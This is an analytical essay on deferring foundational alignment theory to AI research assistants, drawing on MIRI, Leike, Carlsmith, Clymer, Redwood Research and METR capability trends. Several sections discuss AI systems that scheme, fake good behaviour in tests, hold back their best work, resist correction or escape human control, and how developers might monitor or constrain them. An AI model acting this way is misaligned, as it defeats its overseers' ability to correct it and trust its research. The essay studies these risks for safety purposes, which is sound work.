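# Leaving Foundational Alignment Theory to AI Research Assistants

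## What foundational alignment theory is, and what deferring it means

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Much of it consists of experiments on existing systems. Foundational alignment theory, which its practitioners call agent foundations, is a smaller and more mathematical branch. It seeks precise concepts and theorems about agency, goals, reasoning and correctability that would hold for any sufficiently capable AI, whatever its design. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, the independent researcher Altair compares the hoped-for result with Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about the motion of physical objects, and with the Church–Turing thesis, which did something similar for the limits of computing. Nobody has yet produced a comparable theory of agents, and the dispute is over whether human researchers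 should work on one now or leave it to later AI systems.

Four topics recur in foundational alignment theory. Decision theory is about which of an agent's available actions is best, and what "would happen" under the actions the agent does not in fact take. Work on logical uncertainty concerns how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to claims that already follow from what it knows, such as the output of a long program it has not run. Embedded agency, which Demski and Garrabrant survey in *Embedded Agency* (2019), concerns agents that are physical parts of the world they reason about, and so cannot model that world in every detail or leave themselves out of the model. Corrigibility means that an AI lets its operators correct it or shut it down, and does not try to manipulate or resist them.

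### The original case for doing the theory early

The programme developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In December 2014, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) presented a plan with six supporting papers, on corrigibility, decision theory, logical uncertainty, reasoning about self-improving agents, realistic world-models and the learning of human values. Soares and Fallenstein first titled the overview paper *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), then revised it for a 2017 anthology as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the institute chose the later title to distinguish this work from a second agenda, on machine-learning systems, which was to take about half of its research time. By 2024, according to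 the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute expected to rank policy and communications above all research.

Soares and Fallenstein begin from the limits of testing. They describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm was used to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks of the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. If the experimenters had simulated the board with only the features that seemed relevant, the algorithm would never have found this solution. A system smarter than its designers could find stranger shortcuts. Soares granted in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) that extensive testing is essential, but he and Fallenstein also wanted a formal understanding, with an exact account of the problem the system has to solve and an explanation of why this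 particular system should solve it. They thought work on the account of the problem could start at once, although the explanation would have to wait until the system existed.

Their model for this is computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, and concluded that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step of a calculating machine is determined by the one before, while the position on a chessboard never determines the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized solution, which was to lay out the tree of possible continuations and work back from the finished games. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of idealized solution for general intelligence.

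None of this shows that the theory has to come first, and Soares and Fallenstein concede that application has often preceded theory. They treat alignment differently because a mistake may be impossible to undo. Programmers correct an ordinary AI system by shutting it down and editing its code. A system that is becoming superintelligent, or smarter than the best humans in practically every field, could acquire hardware, alter its own software and create subagents, and under most goals it would have a reason to resist correction. Speed could make this worse. They cite I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine improves itself and the improved machine does the same. In the first version of their paper, they warn that people might learn enough to set one off before they understand reasoning well enough to build an aligned system. They don't argue that superintelligence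 will arrive suddenly. Their argument requires only a serious possibility that it will, and the premise, central to Altair's own agenda, that people may get only one chance to build something safe.

People have doubted the timing of this work since the agenda was published. In the discussion under *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a reader who had enjoyed the paper suspected that safety theory and AI capability would have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype would be immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Another commenter pointed out that engineers of bridges and aircraft knew the basic physics and still had to experiment. A defender of the agenda replied that a prototype would help, but that none existed, that it might be some time before one did, and that it was imprudent to neglect safety research until then. That reply is now partly out of date, because researchers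 have general-purpose AI systems to study, and some use these systems in their theoretical work.

### What a gradual takeoff changes

Takeoff usually means AI's progress from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. If it takes days or weeks, humans will almost certainly not develop any missing theory before it ends. A gradual takeoff takes years and produces many intermediate systems, each somewhat more capable than the ones before it.

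That weakens the 2014 case in two ways. Developers may survive a mistake in an intermediate system, learn from it and try again. Some intermediate systems could also do research while people can still supervise them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks someone will probably have AIs capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts before any loss of control. This is the reasoning behind the proposal to defer the theory, which here means leaving the foundational questions unsolved for now in the expectation that such systems will solve them.

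If a gradual takeoff ends in superintelligence, it may still produce a system that nobody can correct, and any theory that the system's safety depends on has to exist by the time it arrives. But AIs as well as humans might be available to write that theory.

How much to leave to the machines is a further question, and one can answer it in at least three ways:

- **Defer everything.** Human researchers work on making near-future AI systems useful and trustworthy, and leave the questions about agency to those systems along with the answers.
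- **Defer the solutions, but settle the questions first.** Humans work out what they are asking and what would count as a right answer, and AI systems then search for it.
- **Defer nothing essential.** Humans must themselves understand whatever the safety of the first very powerful systems rests on, before anyone builds them. AI can help with the rest.

The MIRI agenda fits better under the middle heading than under the last, where one might expect to find it. Soares and Fallenstein state that not every part of the problem needs to be solved in advance, and that early smarter-than-human systems could take over the design of safer ones if people can trust those early systems' research enough. They limited the agenda to work that they thought, for two separate reasons, nobody could safely delegate.

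One reason not to leave this theory to AI assistants is that an AI with incentives to deceive its programmers is the wrong party to ask for a design that removes those incentives. Computer vision is different, since nearly any agent has a reason to want better eyesight. The other reason is that people need to know what they are delegating. Someone who understands Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, can ask a machine for better approximations to it. Before probability theory existed, a person could only have asked for good ways of changing how confident one is, and it is hard to see how they could have told a good response from a bad one. If the assistants turn out to be honest, the first argument loses its force but the second still applies.

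### Assistants, alignment MVPs and hand-off

"Leaving it to AI" can also mean different divisions of labour. A theorist can use an AI as an assistant, which does pieces of the work while the theorist chooses the problem and judges the result. This defers none of the theory, and some theorists already work this way. In a 2026 discussion, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one researcher reports that a colleague tries to give language models something to do at least once a day. The models do best at finding known facts, and occasionally they complete a proof that is technically dense but conceptually simple.

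An alignment MVP, as Carlsmith defines it, is AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. The name comes from Jan Leike, who borrowed "minimum viable product" from the software business. The idea is appealing because an alignment MVP should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and may be much easier. However, it must be good at *all* the tasks, including foundational theory if alignment turns out to need it.

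Hand-off is when humans no longer meaningfully help ensure the quality or safety of the research. Carlsmith distinguishes this from the alignment MVP. Humans could let an automated research process run, evaluate its work as it comes out, and step in only when they find a problem. In principle, this could continue even with AI researchers well above human level, but in practice it depends on whether humans can tell when there is a problem. If they cannot judge the answers to foundational questions, deferring those questions comes close to a hand-off, even if nobody intended one.

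### Which parts of the theory people can check

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" domains, evaluators check whether a well-defined metric improved. Much AI capabilities research is in this category, as is some alignment research, such as work to reduce how often models cheat on their tasks.

The questions in "normal science" are looser, such as whether an experiment was useful, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what it predicts. Humans have still answered them well, with clear progress and a lot of agreement among experts. Carlsmith credits this to experiments and the formal methods of mathematics and logic. He counts mathematics itself as normal science because even unaided humans have a decent record of judging whether a piece of mathematics is correct.

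"Conceptual research" can't be checked by experiment or mathematics. People think, argue and come to a view, but never find out whether they were right. His clearest examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate, where disagreement is widespread and hard to resolve. The label describes how work is evaluated, not how deep the thinking was. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because other physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Work can also move between classes. As AI systems improved, researchers became able to run experiments on ideas about deceptive AI that had been pure theory.

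Foundational theory is partly conceptual and partly normal science. Carlsmith classes most of it as conceptual, including attempts to understand the nature of agency, to formalize alignment-relevant concepts, and to formalize reasoning under logical uncertainty. Yet theorems are a large part of what the field produces, and he counts mathematics as normal science. The tension goes away if we separate the theory's definitions from its theorems, which Altair lists as separate research activities with different standards. A formal definition succeeds if people broadly agree that it captures the relevant aspects of the intuitive concept, while a theorem succeeds if somebody proves it.

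An example from the MIRI agenda shows how much these standards can differ. In 2007, Legg and Hutter proposed a universal measure of intelligence. It scores an agent by how well it can learn about its environment and collect reward across many possible environments, where the reward depends on what the agent observes. A competent mathematician can check proofs about this measure, but Soares and Fallenstein's objection would hold even if the mathematics were flawless. They argue that the measure defines the wrong thing for their purposes, because an agent with a very high score would probably seize control of its own observation channel instead of bringing about whatever the reward was meant to track.

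One proposed repair is to score what happens in the world as well as what the agent sees, but this requires choices of definition that are not a matter of calculation. Suppose the goal is to have a lot of diamond, specified by its atomic structure. The agent's model of the world may be a computer program that simulates quantum physics and contains nothing labelled "atom", so someone has to decide which patterns in the program count as diamond. Every fix of this sort requires another choice of definition.

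Theorems can sometimes count against a definition. Hutter and colleagues defined a way to assign starting probabilities to logical sentences that seemed desirable. Sawin and Demski then proved that no computable procedure can approximate it, which counts heavily against it as a guide for real machines. But such a proof only rules candidates out. Soares and Fallenstein remark that it is unclear which properties of such an assignment are desirable and which are possible. An AI system could settle what is possible with a proof that humans or software can verify line by line. If it also proposed which properties are desirable, someone would have to decide whether to agree.

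## The argument for leaving the theory to later AI systems

The idea of saving hard questions for better minds predates current plans to automate alignment research. In the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that a superintelligence, or even people with moderately enhanced intelligence, would be better than today's thinkers at fundamental questions in science and philosophy. He suggests that we "could postpone work on some of the eternal questions for a little while" (quoted in Haggstrom, 2014) and concentrate in the meantime on making sure that we have competent successors. Bostrom adds in a footnote that he doesn't want everyone to stop doing pure mathematics or philosophy.

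According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, Bostrom thinks of a discovery as making an answer available earlier than it would otherwise have been. For many questions in mathematics and philosophy, it hardly matters when the answer arrives. He quotes a colleague's remark that a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of something important and didn't do it. Timing matters a lot for AI safety, and Bostrom lists technical safety work among the things worth doing now.

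As it stands, Bostrom's argument counts against deferring foundational theory, because the theory's questions resemble the eternal ones but must be answered by a deadline. The argument supports deferral only if the competent successors will arrive before that deadline and people can make them trustworthy without the theory. One member of the reading group drew the opposite lesson from the book, writing that its hardest problems are philosophical ones about value, so an ideal planner would slow down the rest of science and wait for philosophy to catch up.

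### Leike's minimum viable product

Leike's *Alignment MVP* (2022), which he wrote while working on alignment at OpenAI, argues that humans can currently solve only a tiny fraction of all problems, and that finding a once-and-for-all solution to alignment may not be one of them. It therefore proposes the smaller goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research that will align more capable systems.

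He doesn't think this system has to be smarter than the best human experts. It could work faster than they do and try more things in parallel. He also finds it much easier to judge whether an idea about alignment is promising than to come up with a good one, so a laboratory could sample a hundred ideas from a model, or a million, and keep the best. When he wrote, the field had more projects than people to carry them out, and the system would let organisations turn computing power into alignment research. It wouldn't need access to the open internet, or have to reveal everything it knew, as long as it was sometimes helpful.

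The plan doesn't require humans to have fundamentally new ideas about alignment. Leike thinks existing training methods might be enough if people can recognise a good alignment proposal, perhaps with help from an AI they trust. One of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. He points out that people who can't recognise a good proposal will also fail to adopt the good ones that humans write.

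OpenAI took up the plan in 2023. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), Leike discussed a new team that he led with Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem within four years.

### Five premises

Applied to foundational theory, the case for deferral looks like this:

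1. AI systems will be able to do foundational research as well as the best human theorists before any AI can take control away from people.
2. Developers can build such systems without first having the theory.
3. The systems will honestly try to do good research, or developers can get good research out of them anyway.
4. People can tell whether the answers are good, using whatever help they have reason to trust.
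5. The systems will have enough time and computing power to finish before anyone builds an AI whose safety depends on the answers.

If all five premises are true, a human theorist who works on these questions today is mostly speeding up results that would have arrived in time anyway, and could do more good by helping to make the assistants trustworthy. If any premise is false, the plan can fail. Different advocates have defended different premises.

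### Carlsmith's dominance argument

Carlsmith compares two ways of reaching an aligned superintelligence. On the "humans-only path", people do all the research themselves. On the "alignment MVP path", they first build an alignment MVP, then finish the work with its help. He argues that the second path is open whenever the first is.

An aligned superintelligence could safely do alignment research, so it would count as an alignment MVP. Weaker systems would plausibly count too, and Carlsmith assumes that they are no harder to make safe. An alignment MVP is therefore at most as hard to build as an aligned superintelligence, and people who could build the superintelligence could build the MVP. They could then build the superintelligence as well, because they would still have their own abilities, plus a source of research better or more efficient than their own.

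The converse doesn't follow, because people might be unable to align a superintelligence by themselves and yet be able to build an MVP that helps them do it. Carlsmith notes that this makes most sense if the MVP is at least somewhat better than the best humans. If it is only faster, it saves time but doesn't obviously make it possible to solve a problem that humans can't solve alone.

Even when both paths are open, he expects the one through the MVP to be quicker and more likely to succeed. Building a machine to do a task makes sense when the task is hard to do alone, the machine would help a lot, and the machine is much easier to build than the task is to do. Folding your own laundry doesn't meet these conditions, but he thinks alignment plausibly does. He grants that one could object that almost all the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence is already present in automating the research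 safely. But he also points out that people usually imagine developers automating AI research bit by bit until the automated researchers take over, rather than humans building superintelligence directly, and it is natural to ask whether alignment could go the same way.

The argument is hard to fault on its own terms, but some of its strength comes from defining an alignment MVP as safe. In practice, a developer has a system that has passed some tests, and if the developer mistakes it for an MVP, the result could be worse than if humans had worked alone. Carlsmith suspects that much of the resistance to automating alignment research comes from this. In his reading, many critics accept AI help in principle but think a workable MVP requires more successful alignment work by humans than its advocates are planning on.

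A second gap matters more for foundational theory. The argument compares the difficulty of two projects but doesn't establish whether the theory is part of the first or only of the second. If people can't make even a human-level AI researcher reliably correctable without a theory of corrigibility, the MVP path may still be the better one, but humans would have to develop that theory before taking it.

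### Automating the empirical research first

Carlsmith has a separate reason for thinking that most of the theory can wait. He assumes that the full path to a safe superintelligence will involve a lot of conceptual research, but he is "cautiously optimistic" that people can build the MVP without major advances of that kind. Creating an AI that does physics doesn't necessarily require doing much physics, and he thinks alignment may be similar. In his view, the MVP mainly requires much more of the experimental work that alignment researchers already do.

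He admits he could be wrong about this. If building the MVP took so much conceptual research that humans needed a lot of AI help, that help would have to come from something other than an MVP.

He therefore proposes that developers first automate empirical alignment research, which is easier to check. They would then use all this new labour to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research, so that they could automate that too.

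An evaluator can look at a piece of work or at whatever produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or can ask about the professors' reputations and the peer review. Carlsmith suggests experiments to improve both kinds of evaluation. To study how well people can judge the work itself, researchers could:

- keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce them;
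- plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance lets those people catch them;
- assign one AI to argue for a true answer and another to argue for a false one, and see which forms of debate lead an ignorant judge to the truth.

To study the AI that produces the theory, researchers could train a model on easy problems and test it on somewhat harder ones. The results would be evidence about how it behaves on problems too hard for anyone to check. Researchers could also examine the model's internal workings for signs of deception.

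Most of these tests require somebody to know the answer already, which is a problem for foundational theory. Researchers can hide a string theory result from a model, but they have no accepted definition of agency to hide. Carlsmith grants that the truth is harder to get at in philosophy. He replies that analytic philosophers agree fairly well about what counts as good work or a forceful objection, even when they disagree about the big questions, so researchers could run the tests on narrower points. That would help an evaluator recognise philosophical work that meets the profession's standards, but it wouldn't show that the conclusions were true.

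Carlsmith asks only for evaluation good enough to get top-human-level research out of AIs capable of it, and then for a very large amount of that research. This is a sensible goal if the best human theorists would eventually have reached the right theory. If they would have gone on disagreeing, it is less clear what the AIs should be trained to match. Carlsmith raises this problem himself when he asks who decides what counts as top-human-level alignment research.

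One commenter makes a sharper version of this argument in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a discussion of Leike's post. The commenter argues that work in mathematics, physics and computer science is easy to evaluate because those fields have robust formulations of their central concepts. Alignment doesn't have them yet, and foundational research on agency aims to find them. If that is right, deferring the theory also defers what would help people check the assistants' answers. Another commenter replied that even robust formulations are much easier to recognise than to invent. That is plausible, but people may still not recognise them reliably, which they would need to do before building on the assistants' results.

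In the same discussion, a commenter who is evidently Leike, since he refers to Leike's blog as his own, concedes that humans are unlikely to be able to reject every bad proposal, though he isn't certain about the first systems that do useful alignment research. He puts more hope in a weaker claim, that humans with AI assistance will be better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

Others in the discussion challenged his point that people who can't judge an AI's proposals can't judge human ones either. A human author may make an honest mistake, but is unlikely to have optimised the proposal to look safe when it isn't. Readers of human research rely on this all the time, usually without thinking about it, but they would need other evidence that an AI was acting in good faith.

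### Passing the work down the generations

The first trustworthy system only has to help align a slightly more capable successor, which would help align the next one, until some generation can solve the alignment problem for superintelligence. The reasoning resembles a proof by induction. People have to establish the first case, a competent and trustworthy initial system, and each system then has to produce a successor with the same qualities. Small steps make this easier because every new system is similar to one its makers have already studied. But small errors can accumulate, so the scheme works only if each generation notices and repairs the errors it inherits.

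Carlsmith points to a similar analysis by the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer, who focuses on AI that developers trust enough to replace human researchers. Clymer's question is when "passing the buck" in this way would be safer than keeping humans in charge. He gives two conditions that would together be sufficient:

- **Capability.** The AIs are better than the people they replace at everything that matters for the task.
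- **Trust.** The AIs are at least as trustworthy as those people. They are about as safe as they appear to be, and will remain so until the task is finished.

Clymer expects capability to be the easier condition to verify. For example, developers could remove a year or two of research from the training data and see whether the AIs rediscover it. Like Carlsmith's string theory experiment, this test works only for questions that somebody has already answered, so capability may not be as easy to verify for foundational theory.

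Trust is difficult for a different reason. An AI that behaves well in tests will probably behave well on similar work, provided it isn't faking, but a project equivalent to years of human research isn't very similar to any test a developer can practically run. Clymer proposes that the AIs keep testing one another as the work becomes more complex. This will help only if they don't all go wrong in the same circumstances. If they were copies of one model, a single persuasive philosophical argument might change the values of all of them, and none would report the problem.

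Both conditions compare AIs with humans, so they are weaker than they may sound. AIs could meet both and still fail to produce the theory, or cause a disaster, if human researchers would have done no better. That standard is reasonable for someone choosing between handing over the work now and continuing with human oversight, but it offers little reassurance to someone deciding whether to neglect the theory for the next few years.

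### The basin of good deference

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an AI as being in the "basin of good deference" if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the AIs it creates are more so, without causing a catastrophe along the way. Just as a ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls towards the bottom, the first AIs could be imperfect as long as they were good enough to start this process of improvement.

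The idea extends an older one, that a sufficiently corrigible AI would help people make it more corrigible. Redwood Research hopes that the first AIs will remain correctable by some group of humans and pass this property on to later generations, which will clarify its edge cases as necessary. This would defer part of a foundational question, since people would begin with a usable but incomplete notion of corrigibility and AIs would complete it.

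The problem is that the first AIs would already have to be very good. According to Redwood Research, they would need sound judgement in areas with little or no feedback, and they would have to do "philosophically loaded" work well even though people couldn't effectively check it. Foundational theory requires more or less the same abilities. An AI can't get them from scratch in the basin, because it needs a fair amount of them to enter it. Humans could fill in where the first AIs were weak, for instance by making the strategic decisions, and could presumably keep control of the definitions as well, but only until human work became too slow to keep up.

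Redwood Research finds it unclear how the basin works, how easily AIs would end up in it, and whether it exists, although it is fairly confident that something like it does. It thinks AIs that start well have a pretty high chance, perhaps over 90%, of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as a month, over other dangers. Whether AIs will start well is the part most in doubt. The analysis also mostly assumes that somebody has separately dealt with scheming, which Redwood Research considers a large fraction of the difficulty.

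Redwood Research doesn't recommend deference as an ideal either. It describes a rushed handover as hugely risky and would much rather have more time. If developers must defer, it wants them to choose AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum required, because more capable AIs are more likely to be schemers.

*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects to the whole approach without examining its details. It argues that AI companies that plan to use AI to align its successors are admitting they don't expect to solve alignment themselves, and that they intend to solve a problem of unknown difficulty with a method nobody has used. Leike could accept most of this description, since he begins from the possibility that humans can't solve the problem unaided. The objection is a good reason not to count on the method, but a much weaker reason not to prepare to use it.

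### Whether a capable theorist would already be dangerous

The main objection from MIRI is that an AI would already be capable enough to be dangerous by the time it could solve the theory, so people would never get a safe period in which to ask for its help.

Carlsmith cites several versions of the objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, imagines training an AI to play him as an actress would, and doubts that she could do it successfully "without her going dangerous". He thinks an AI able to do this would be past the point at which a mind starts to reflect on itself and make itself more coherent. Soares broadly endorses a related account, in which doing certain kinds of research well requires an AI to keep asking what it is trying to achieve and why. The AI might then decide that what it really wants is different from what it has been pursuing, and its developers may have no specific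 reason to expect the new aims to be good.

Yudkowsky also worries about what an AI has to know to work on alignment. It has to understand AI design, game theory and computer security, and think in detail about how AI systems fail. If it is a language model, it will also be very good at human psychology. Much of this knowledge would help an AI trying to escape human control.

Carlsmith replies, first, that AIs capable of top-human-level alignment research may not be schemers by default. In 2025, he thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming, and he expected developers to build research-capable systems in much the same way if those systems came soon. Scheming requires an AI to understand its own situation and plan towards long-term goals, whereas an AI doing research might only have to complete limited tasks. Such an AI can contribute to a field with a long-term aim without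 having that aim itself.

Second, if such AIs did scheme by default, developers might be able to detect and prevent it with help from less capable systems. As a last resort, they might get useful work even from scheming AIs. They would have to check the output rigorously, stop the AIs from holding back their best work, and deny them opportunities to do harm. Carlsmith finds this option frightening and would first look for another plan, such as restraining AI development.

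On the dangerous subject matter, he agrees that narrower research would be safer, other things being equal. But AI systems trained on internet text have already been exposed to all these topics, and he thinks the additional risk is worth taking.

These replies work better for some kinds of alignment research than for others. Carlsmith suggests that interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and scalable oversight may not require much awareness of the wider situation. It is harder to imagine an AI developing a theory of goals and correctability without noticing that the theory applies to itself. The last resort, getting research from schemers, is also least promising for this kind of theory. Carlsmith is less optimistic about getting conceptual work from schemers than empirical or formally checkable work, because conceptual work is harder to check. Developers might therefore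 be able to use proofs from an AI they distrusted, but they would be unwise to rely on its definitions.

MIRI's objection has little explicit argument behind it. One commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* writes that Yudkowsky hasn't really explained why AI able to help with alignment would inevitably be trying to kill people. The commenter suspects that the view rests on a belief that explosive self-improvement will begin before AI becomes good at other kinds of research. The commenter also points out that Yudkowsky once described getting an AI to understand human language as a very hard problem. Language models became good at it without becoming able to kill everyone. This mistaken intuition is a reason to be less confident about the order in which other abilities will appear, though it doesn't refute the objection.

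### What a gradual takeoff adds

Gradual progress helps most with the first premise. If AI becomes able to do the theory before it becomes able to take over, slower progress lengthens the time between the two. If the ability to take over comes first, as Yudkowsky argues, there is no such interval. Slower progress would still give humans more time to work on the theory, which is a reason for them to do that work themselves.

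A gradual takeoff also makes smaller steps between generations more likely and gives the assistants more time to finish the theory. It allows more experiments on intermediate systems, which may reveal whether they scheme and how far developers can get without the theory. But it doesn't make the systems honest or ensure that people can build a trustworthy one before they have the theory. More time also doesn't remove the basic problem of judging a definition when no experiment or proof can show whether it is right.

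Progress might also stop being gradual around the time AI begins to contribute significantly to alignment research, which Leike names as one of the main downsides of his proposal. Empirical alignment research involves much the same work as machine-learning research, so by then AI may already be automating its own development. He expects that automation to happen whether or not anyone builds an alignment MVP.

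Someone can support Leike's plan without giving up on research by humans. The first commenter on his post calls weak AI systems that help with alignment extremely important, and says they may make the commenter's own work irrelevant in the long term. But the commenter thinks doing alignment research now is about as important as getting good research out of early AI systems, because delegation can fail in so many ways. The commenter adds that if alignment is the most important task to automate, doing a lot of it is a good way to learn how to automate it.

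## How much time a gradual takeoff would leave

Deferring the theory requires a period in which AI systems can do foundational research and people can still correct them. The period begins when some system becomes good enough at theory, and ends when some system, perhaps at another company, becomes too powerful to correct. Nobody knows when either will happen, but researchers measure how quickly AI is improving at other work, which gives a rough idea of how long the period would last.

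### How fast AI is improving

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

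In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

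At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about a year. If AI becomes a competent theorist once it can handle month-long projects, and uncontrollable once it can handle year-long ones, the period between would last about thirteen months. Both thresholds are guesses, and the ability to take control may not depend on project length at all, but the calculation shows how short a "gradual" takeoff could be.

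The trend is less certain than its smooth curve suggests. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that software could score every task in the original set, which left little room for open-ended work or value judgements. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that AI manages only much shorter tasks in real research. He finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, useful AI theorists are further away than the chart implies, and humans have longer to work on the theory themselves.

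METR also spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Its findings, published on 5 November 2026, point towards less time. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with the research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers must rely heavily on METR's judgement. The benchmark scores behind the estimate also cover tasks that are easy to verify.

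The result surprised some well-informed people. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic also publishes its own measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads": it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of Anthropic's AI research at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though none of the work was fully autonomous.

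OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. By March 2028 it aims to have an AI researcher that can make progress on "deep learning and alignment", a target that The Indian Express describes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

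These figures cover software, machine-learning research and other well-defined work, not foundational theory. An AI could improve at all of that work without getting better at finding the right definition of agency. METR's November tasks are a little closer to foundational theory, since they include scoring philosophical arguments. Models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even a model that judged arguments well might be unable to produce a theory.

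### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

If each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner, the period could shrink after it has begun. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers added no more researchers or computing power. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort and so leads to still better algorithms.

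The strength of this loop is the product of three numbers. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another:

*(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability)*

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three numbers is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues put the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the third number at 6.5. The middle number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means a model one point higher on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

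For comparison, they take a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic engineers reported and spread it over the 16 points of progress since February 2025. That gives 9% per point, which is below the threshold even though it is based on a figure that is probably too high. A gain of 15% per point would have compounded to about ninefold over the same 16 points.

The Indian Express reports that by October 2026, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model were estimating a twelvefold gain. This doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The estimates came from informal polls, which METR considers very weak evidence, and the internal models are presumably more than 16 points ahead of the starting point. Anthropic was also still adding computing power, so its faster progress could depend partly on inputs that are fixed in the takeoff model.

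Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of AI on research productivity to keep rising, though shortages of data or of computing power for experiments could break the feedback loop. In a note for METR (2026), two of the coauthors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which software research is fully automated but only 5% of research in other sectors is. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, but a system too powerful to correct could appear well before the end of such a process.

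### How much work there would be

Whether the time available is enough depends on how much work is needed. In one attempt to quantify the case for an early hand-off, a hypothetical responsible company has a rival that is perhaps three months from explosive self-improvement. To manage the danger, the company needs advances in machine learning, the theory of agency and philosophy that might take humans 25 to 125 years. Making them in three months would require working 100 to 500 times faster than humans.

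The proposed speed-up is the product of three factors. AIs might think 50 times faster than humans, working around the clock might add a factor of 3, and expanding from 1,000 researchers to 100,000 might add a factor of 10 to 20. The total is 1,500 to 3,000, which leaves some room for losses. But this assumes that AIs don't wait for anyone to check their work. With humans overseeing them, perhaps through structured debates between AIs, the same analysis suggests that a factor of 10 is feasible and 100 probably isn't. At a factor of 10, even the low estimate of 25 years of work would shrink only to two and a half years.

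These assumptions are illustrative, and foundational theory is only part of the workload, but the analysis does show how a company could get trapped. A company whose AIs are too slow may train more capable ones, which uses up some of its lead and forces it to train still more capable ones to meet the deadline.

Redwood Research frames the problem in terms of a "deference-goodness tax". Deference-goodness is whatever makes AIs better aligned and more effective at the work people need to trust them with, beyond what comes with general capability. The tax is the effort needed to keep successive AIs in the basin of good deference, relative to the effort spent making them more capable. It could be negligible if researchers find scalable methods before the hand-off, or it could be ten times the capabilities effort.

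At ten times, safety would need about 91% of the combined effort. By Raj's account, it received around 6% of the computing power for AI research at Anthropic in a sample week in July 2026. The comparison is rough because computing power is a poor measure of safety work that consists mostly of thinking. For the same reason, Redwood Research hopes the tax will fall as AI makes thinking more abundant relative to computing power.

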